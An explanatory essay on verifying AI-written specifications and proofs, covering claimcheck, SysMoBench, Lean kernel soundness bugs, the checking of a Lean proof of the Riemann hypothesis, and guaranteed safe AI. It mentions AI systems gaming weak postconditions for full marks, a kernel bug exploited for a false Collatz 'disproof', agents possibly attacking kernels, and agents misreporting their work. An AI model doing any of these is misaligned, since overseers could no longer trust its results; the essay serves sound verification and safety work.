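The faults in the reference specifications suggest that even specifications written by experts need checking. Of the 16 faults in VERINA, 12 were postconditions that were too weak. Feng and colleagues found another 18 faults among the 161 tasks of a second benchmark, CLEVER, and nearly all were weak postconditions. An AI could have written a wrong program for one of these tasks, proved that it met the specification and received full marks. Random testing exposed 13 of the VERINA faults in nine minutes, while the equivalence proofs took about eight hours, so it makes sense to run the tests first.

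Two specifications may be equivalent even if a prover can't show it. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted translations, each pair from the same textbook statement, and tried to prove in Lean that the two versions were equivalent. They succeeded for 113 pairs. The other 70 remained undecided because the proof search reached its limit before finding a proof.

Equivalence proofs can also show that a judge is unreliable when there is no reference. In the same study, GPT-5.2 had accepted one translation and rejected the other in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent. At least one verdict in each pair must have been wrong, but the proof doesn't show which.

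### Translating back into English without seeing the request

Without a reference, a checker has to compare the formal specification with the original request. The simplest method is to show both to an AI and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that seeing the request biases the model. A model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to read the specification as a description of sorting and may overlook a missing clause.

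The tool claimcheck divides the work between two models. The first receives only the specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees. The second receives this description and the original request, but not the specification, and judges whether they express the same guarantee. In one test, the request was for a program that removes the first element of a list, but the specification required the result to equal the list from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model described this as all elements except the last one, and the second identified that the program would remove the last element instead of the first.

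To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text. Of these, 362 use Dafny, and the rest use theorem statements in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Researchers usually create mismatched pairs by damaging faithful ones, so a judge could score well by noticing signs of editing, without understanding either text. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also edited faithful pairs without changing their meaning, for example by replacing a statement *P* with "true and *P*" or "not not *P*", or by merging two Dafny postconditions into one. These edited pairs make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs, so a judge that rejects whatever looks edited would get most of the faithful pairs wrong.

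The main score is macro recall, the average of the success rates on faithful and defective pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6% to 84.0% in a single call. Claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the English descriptions and Sonnet comparing them. The gain was 4.2 to 6.0 points over a single call that included the list of harmless rewordings and common errors.

Further tests support the explanation that hiding the request from the first model helps. When that model could see the request, the share of defective pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if the model's descriptions echoed the request. Showing the specification to the second model lowered the overall score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

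On Dafny, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful pairs and rejected 94.5% of the defective ones, the rates used in the earlier examples. On Lean, most of its gain in average score came from accepting more faithful statements, and it caught fewer defects than the single call with the list (88.4% instead of 95.9%). A higher average score therefore doesn't always make a pass stronger evidence. By the odds formula, a pass from claimcheck multiplies the odds that a Lean statement is faithful by only about 7.5, compared with about 17 for a pass from the single call. On Dafny, a pass from claimcheck is the stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by about 17, compared with about 11 for the single call.

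Stronger judges also seem to need the extra step less. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% in a single call without the list. With the list, it came within a point of a two-step version in which the second model also sees the specification. Amster and colleagues did not compare it with the better two-step version, which hides the specification from the second model.

In the Isabelle and Rocq sets, more than four-fifths of the deliberately damaged pairs negated the statement, which is easy to notice. A different method may work better on real mistakes. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Mathesis*, which used DeepSeek-V3 to judge Lean statements that AI models had written and people had labelled. In that study, translating back into English scored 0.65 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while direct comparison scored 0.85.

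A similar bias arises when an AI can see the program while writing its specification, as in the study of faulty programs by Wang and colleagues. Each of their three models wrote a faithful specification that exposed the fault for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. Of GPT-5.5's specifications that passed verification despite the fault, 27 had copied it and 6 were too weak to exclude it. Copying makes verification easy, as another of their examples shows. The request is for the number of cells after *n* steps in a shape that grows by a layer of cells at each step, and the program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. A specification that repeats this formula passes at once, but the proof shows only that the program computes its own formula. When GPT-5.5 was also given the request, it wrote a specification that followed the shape's definition step by step, and the solver could not complete the proof.

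Hiding the program from the models at first made little difference. Wang and colleagues had them work out the conditions from the request alone, then write the full specification with the program in view. Across the three models, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts.

### From the formal model to the code

Even when the specification is faithful, a proof gives little assurance about a program if it concerns an inaccurate model of that program. This risk is greatest when an AI reads the code and writes a separate model for the verification tool. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI does this for eleven real systems, including parts of an operating system and databases that run on several machines. The AI writes its models in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of possible states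 and the steps between them.

A model gets four scores. The first two are for valid syntax and for running without errors. The third is for conformance to the real code. To measure it, Cheng and colleagues add logging to the system, run it, and check whether the model allows the recorded sequence of events. The fourth is for invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state, such as no two threads holding the same lock. Conformance alone would not be enough, because a model that allowed every possible step would match any recording, but it would break the invariants. A recording covers only what the system did during that run, so a high conformance score doesn't prove that the model matches the code.

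*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for a company that sells verification services, reports that leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance. In one case, Claude was asked to model the code of Etcd, a database that keeps several machines in agreement through a published protocol called Raft. It produced essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. A proof about that model would apply to the published protocol, but not necessarily to Etcd's code. In another case, a model of a system called ZooKeeper kept old votes in a set, while the real code overwrites them with new ones.

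The verified compression library from April 2026 avoids this problem because the program is written in Lean and the theorems are about that same code. Those theorems did not cover the two bugs that the attacking agent found. According to kirancodes.me, the unverified archive reader takes a size from the file and requests that much memory without comparing it with the length of the file, a check that the ordinary unzip program makes.

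The bug in Lean's runtime resembles the one in binary search. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* is the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps round to 23. The program may then try to read far more data into a 23-byte space.

Researchers found the same pattern in 2011 when they tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. They found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the optimisation stages that the proof covered. People who rely on verified software therefore need to know which parts have theorems and what those theorems assume.

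## Checking a machine-written proof

Mathematicians checking a formal proof in pure mathematics need to establish only that the formal statement matches what was intended and that the proof is valid. They don't have to consider how a program runs or what people do with its output. In 2026 AI systems wrote many formal proofs, some millions of lines long, so mathematicians had to find ways to check work that nobody would ever read in full.

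Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to do this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post gives four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

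### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a version in Lean that amounts to this:

*for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ*

The statement looks right and compiles in Lean, but compiling shows only that it is well formed. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

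Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. But an AI could prove a version that covered only *n* = 3, which Euler settled in the eighteenth century, and Lean would accept the proof.

A reader can also mistake a formal proof of a lesser theorem for a proof of the main one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a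 problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who assumed that every result with accompanying Lean code had been proved in Lean would have been wrong about those 38 results.

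The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Proof assistants are good at catching this kind of error, but none of the three papers had Lean code. When Buzzard wrote the post in November, nobody had systematically asked the four questions about many of the papers that did have code, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

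An expert can usually compare a short Lean statement with a paper easily, but this gets much harder when the statement uses concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, doesn't yet define. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. They include definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

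Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described a different group, the list would be missing a real simple group, so the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. But as with programs, a successful proof is no evidence that the statement is strong enough, because the theorem could still be proved if its definitions let in too many groups.

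A proof may solve a problem exactly as published and still not answer the question people had in mind. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether they can "blow up", meaning that the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that they can, if a carefully constructed external force acts on the fluid. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official problem statement, written in 2000, allows such a force in one of its options, so the proof settles the problem as written. But most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force, and three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Checking the proof could not have exposed this gap, because it was in the problem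 statement.

### Does the code compile?

Lean checks a project's proofs as it compiles them, so anyone who wants to confirm a result has to compile the code themselves or rely on someone who has. Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

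Code can also compile without proving anything of interest. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that the build process must compile the file with the main theorem, or Lean never checks it. The proof must also use only Lean's standard axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. Anyone can add an axiom to a project, even one that asserts the theorem itself. Lean's placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof and produces only a warning. A single command lists everything that a theorem assumes, including added axioms and placeholders.

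### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

A theorem in a large project may look correct but mean something other than what was intended, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the code. For example, if a project defined its own "zeta function" that is never zero, a theorem about the zeros of that function could look exactly like the Riemann hypothesis and be trivially true.

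A tool called comparator guards against this. Someone first writes a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, leaving the proof blank. Comparator then checks that the theorem in the project has the same statement and uses the same definitions. People have to read and understand only the challenge file, not the project. This works best when Mathlib already has all the definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, someone would still have to read the 5,600 lines.

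### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

All these checks rely on the kernel to reject invalid proofs, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted one. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception. The "disproof" contained no placeholders, and nanoda, a kernel that a different programmer had written in a different language, also accepted it.

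The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. An ill-formed expression hidden there let the proof reach a contradiction, from which any statement follows. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to prove any theorem, even when people ran comparator. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes it as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's usual front end would have rejected the expression, so the definition had to go straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

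Some people suggested blocking code that can bypass the front end. De Moura, Lean's creator, rejected this because an attacker could also write compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad input without help from other software.

Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it skip a different check. The proof hid an expression that the official kernel never inspected and that nanoda inspected but wrongly accepted. Someone had reported nanoda's bug and its developer had fixed it a week before the Lean report, so only people with an out-of-date copy were fooled. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

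De Moura takes the episode as support for independent kernels, because it took two different bugs in two programs for the false proof to pass. Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew nearly the opposite lesson in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Outside checking also requires a system to store every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson objects to carrying that burden for a backup that can fail too.

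Paulson would prefer smaller kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the July bug was in one of them. Isabelle constructs such types from a few basic principles, using ordinary proofs outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't make the system accept a contradiction. This takes developers much more work and doesn't remove all risk. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

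Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. The AI found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This is evidence against Paulson's view, because it shows that a second kernel can reject proofs that the first would accept. It doesn't strictly answer him, though, because these were bugs found by a deliberate search, not false theorems that anybody had put forward.

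A second kernel protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. An accidental error in a proof is very unlikely to trigger separate bugs in two kernels. But an attacker can study both kernels and build a proof that exploits bugs in each, as happened with the Collatz proof, so treating the kernels as independent would overstate the protection. An AI agent under pressure to produce a proof might find it easier to attack the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, calls this concern theoretical so far. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to, but he had seen a spike in bugs that people found with AI's help in Lean's kernel, its independent checkers and other proof assistants.

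### Verified kernels

Lean's developers responded by proving that a kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, in a way that makes every accepted theorem true. A contradiction isn't true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof and also answers doubts about whether Lean's logic is sound.

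The guarantee has limits like those of seL4. It assumes that set theory is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the runtime it depends on, where the attack on the compression library exposed a bug. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. To pass both checkers, a false proof that relied on a compiler or runtime bug would need a matching bug in two unrelated sets of tools.

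Con-leche is fast even though it is verified, and can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. Since October 2026 Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, including Con-leche, and one command, "lake check --paranoid", runs them all. But de Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running outside kernels won't scale that far.

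### The Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had an important proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function, ζ, equals zero, and it gives the best possible estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

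The statement, by contrast, takes one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the Lean version, which in ordinary notation is:

*for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2*

The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians have long known. The statement excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, while every function in Lean must return a value everywhere. An expert can read this line in a minute. It relies on a definition of the zeta function, but both the definition and the statement come from Mathlib, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had any say in how the Riemann hypothesis was stated. For the classification of finite simple groups, an AI wrote the definitions as well as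 the proof.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct and that all four of Buzzard's questions had satisfactory answers. Dozens of people compiled the code, and each got the same exported file, which contains the raw proof without the programs that generated it. Comparator and a separate tool in con-leche confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside programmers then accepted the proof. These checkers all worked from the exported file, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

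According to the log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, the exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out tampering with the definitions.

Some of the checkers did not accept the proof at first. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. The newest version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. Lean4lean hit its limit on computing steps in five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Anyone who automates such checks has to distinguish a checker that rejects a proof from one that can't finish.

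Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which started from the files Alpöge had published. All the files compiled and were accepted by the official kernel, and nanoda accepted the roughly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the results depend on. The five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. They include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for the wider family of Dirichlet *L*-functions. Rubinstein also explains why the Lean versions express what mathematicians mean by these hypotheses.

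On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, with identical theorem statements. Rubinstein ran comparator and six kernels on it in five hours, and it passed every check.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks on the original proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. So an AI from the company behind the proof helped check it, and an agent can misreport what it has done. But the verdicts came from the compilers and kernels, not from Claude's judgement. Rubinstein published the scripts and Sutherland published logs and digital fingerprints of the files, so other people could repeat the checks, and many did.

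### Does the written proof hold too?

Many machine-written results come as a pair, with a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for computers to check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result doesn't confirm the written proof, because the two follow different arguments in places. They accept that Lean has established the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

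For example, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but the proof wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked GPT-6 Astra to put this argument into Lean, and the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean correctly accepted this proof, but the written proof is still wrong.

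This happens because people usually judge success by whether Lean accepts the proof. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean version until it passes. Lean checks whether that version proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it preserves the original reasoning. If the written proof has a real error, the AI can only succeed by departing from it.

One of the discrepancies in the Navier-Stokes proof concerns an equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *N* stands for taking the derivative in a fixed direction. Both proofs need to show that the solution *φ* is under control if *F* is. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest size that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. Then the two bounds are:

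*paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄*

*Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅*

*C* and *K* are constants that don't depend on *F*. The paper claims the stronger result, because it needs to control one fewer derivative of *F*. The results differ because the two proofs add up different infinite series. The terms of the series in the Lean proof shrink faster, but using that series requires control of an extra derivative.

The other discrepancy is larger. At one step, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using only a measure of the velocity's size. The Lean proof uses a different argument and gets a different bound, which also depends on how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues found no easy way to compare the two bounds.

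The researchers illustrate both discrepancies with answers from GPT-6 Astra, which took about three minutes on each. They told the model in the prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, so its agreement would be weak evidence on its own. Their own comparison of the equations with the Lean code is stronger evidence.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It describes the contents of its code repository as formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean the main theorems but not every step. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

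The theorem holds despite the discrepancies, because the Lean proof uses its own bounds. But the discrepancies matter to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse part of it. A mathematician who uses the paper's stronger bound in another problem can't cite the Lean proof for it, and has to check that step in the ordinary way. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any others.

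They also argue that no general method can solve the problem. A faithful translation has to resolve every ambiguity in the text, and they show that in general this is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do in every case. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but we can infer little from it about how often a good one would be right about ordinary proofs.

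AI checkers can quickly find possible errors in a proof that exists only in writing. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Someone still has to confirm each problem, and finding none would not have shown that the proof was correct.

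The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the opposite problem because it had no written argument to check. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. He does believe such theorems, but he says mathematicians build their understanding by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they can't, and a certificate doesn't give them that understanding. Rubinstein has begun a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from Claude and other AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them in full.

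## Proving that an AI system itself will behave safely

Before anyone can prove that an AI system will behave safely, they have to describe the system, the people who use it and whatever its actions affect in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, needs no evidence about the physical world, because the hypothesis concerns numbers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove that an AI system will behave safely. Its 17 authors, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering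 later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

A guaranteed safe AI system has a safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. In the simplest case, the statement to prove is:

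*for every situation s that the world model allows, the action the AI chooses in s leads to an outcome that meets the safety specification*

Without a world model, a specification can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, someone might prove that a car's software applies the brakes whenever a sensor sends certain readings, but they couldn't prove that the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian, because that also depends on the road, the brakes and the pedestrian.

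For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model built from driving scenarios, with models of other road users, the weather and the rest of the car. The specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core rules.

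Each part can be weak or strong. The table gives some of the options that Dalrymple and colleagues rank.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A black-box simulator learned from data | Causal models that experts have audited in full | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | English text that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Everything people want, in every context |
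| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests with a known limit on how much they have missed | A proof short enough for people to read |

An AI checker with written instructions uses a weak kind of specification, but some stronger kinds also contain a learned part. For example, a logical formula can use a neural network to decide whether something in view is a person. A proof about such a formula is only as reliable as the network's judgement, so it also has a miss rate.

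### What a proof would establish

A successful proof would show that no situation in the world model leads the system to break the specification. The proof would hold even if nobody understood how the AI makes its choices, but it would not show that the world model is accurate or that the specification captures what people intended.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for *n* steps in the model. Then:

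*P(safe for n steps in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ*

If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is about 90% over 1,000 steps but 37% over 10,000. The true chance may be higher, since the system can stay safe even when the model is wrong. But the guarantee requires a value for *ε*. By the 3/*n* rule, showing from past predictions alone that *ε* is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent predictions without an error. A powerful AI is also likely to create conditions that those predictions didn't cover.

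People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest that the model instead include a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier prove the system safe for all of them. A model for a household robot could allow a person to step in any direction at up to running speed. A larger set makes the proof more trustworthy but leaves fewer actions that the verifier can prove safe, and with a large enough set the robot may have to stand still.

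### What people can prove about neural networks today

The verifier also has to analyze the AI itself, which is usually a neural network. Researchers have compared tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the most recent description of it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

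One long-standing set of problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A rule for a network might be that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "no turn needed" never has the lowest score. The verification tool has to prove that the rule holds for every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, or find a combination that breaks it.

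Many other problems concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For an image *x* and a limit *ε*, the property is:

*for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, the network gives x′ the correct label*

A typical *ε* is 1/255, the smallest step by which the brightness of a pixel can change in an ordinary digital image.

The best tools prove such properties by working out limits on what each part of the network can produce. Take a toy network whose input *x* lies between −1 and 1. It has two units, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and its output is *a* + *b*. Suppose someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1 by itself, so adding their separate limits gives only 2. The tool can do better with straight lines that lie on or above each unit's graph:

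*a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2, so a + b ≤ 1*

The *x* cancels, and the proof is complete. When the limits are too loose, the tool splits the problem, for example into *x* below zero and *x* above zero, and tries again on each part. Each split can double the number of cases. The aircraft networks have 300 units each, so in the worst case a tool would have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though good limits usually let it rule out most of them in groups.

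The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The aircraft networks have only about 13,000, yet some of their original problems took days or were never finished. Another set of problems uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its designers limited the networks to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because larger ones are so hard to verify. These small transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

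The winning tool settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Other results show that the tool could not prove many labels correct and robust, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove the label correct and robust for 66.0% at an *ε* of 2/255. For another network, trained for an *ε* of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the tool ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, with over 16 minutes allowed for each.

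The tools also make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, an unfinished tool gave 955, and the winner gave one. If a tool reports a proof, the organisers accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, because they usually don't know the right answer. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program, like Lean's kernel, can check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal. Until then, tools will sometimes report a proof of something false, just as AI checkers sometimes pass faulty outputs.

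Rounding creates another gap. Many tools assume that a network computes with exact numbers, but computers round at every step, a mismatch like the one that caused the binary search bug. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that proofs which make this assumption are irrelevant to real models. That seems too strong for small networks when the property holds by a wide margin, because rounding errors may be too small to matter. But the competition had to change its rules in 2026 to deal with cases close to the boundary, where the same input can be a counterexample on one computer and not on another.

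### From outputs to outcomes

A few of the competition's problems go beyond a single answer. Nine control tasks ask whether a system will stay safe indefinitely. A network marks out a region of states, and the tool has to prove two things:

*every state in the region is safe*

*from every state in the region, the system's next state is also in the region*

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in the region can never leave it, so the proof covers the system's future behaviour. The same kind of reasoning proves insertion sort correct for lists of every length. But these problems have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. They also include a mathematical description of how the system moves, and the proof holds for the real system only if that description is right.

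In another problem, a neural network controller uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Nobody can list every image the camera might produce, so the researchers trained a second network to generate images from the aircraft's position and heading, with two extra inputs for changes in the surroundings. They joined the two networks, and verification tools try to prove properties of the combination. The image generator serves as the world model, so the proof doesn't apply if the real camera captures an image that the generator never produces, such as one with glare on the lens.

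A set of small text classifiers is the closest the competition comes to chatbots. One is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, and another deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. The tool then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them match no sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and nobody verifies the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

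Hatfield-Dodds considers the parameters of modern AI models "completely intractable to reason about", since even a small language model has a few billion of them. Two years later, no model in the competition came near that size. The leading models are even larger, and a useful claim about one would have to cover long conversations and actions, not just tiny changes to an image.

### Why "never do harm" is hard to specify

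Writing a specification for the behaviour people care about is a separate problem, which faster tools would not solve. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost any fact about the person and their situation. Advice to take aspirin may help one person but endanger another who has a bleeding disorder. A specification based on actual harm would therefore need an extremely detailed world model.

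One alternative is to require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this doesn't require predicting what will happen, but it does require reliably extracting the model's beliefs, and nobody knows how to do that for a black-box system. "Harm" is also vague. People disagree about whether blunt criticism or a risky investment tip harms the person who receives it, and a formal definition has to settle every such case.

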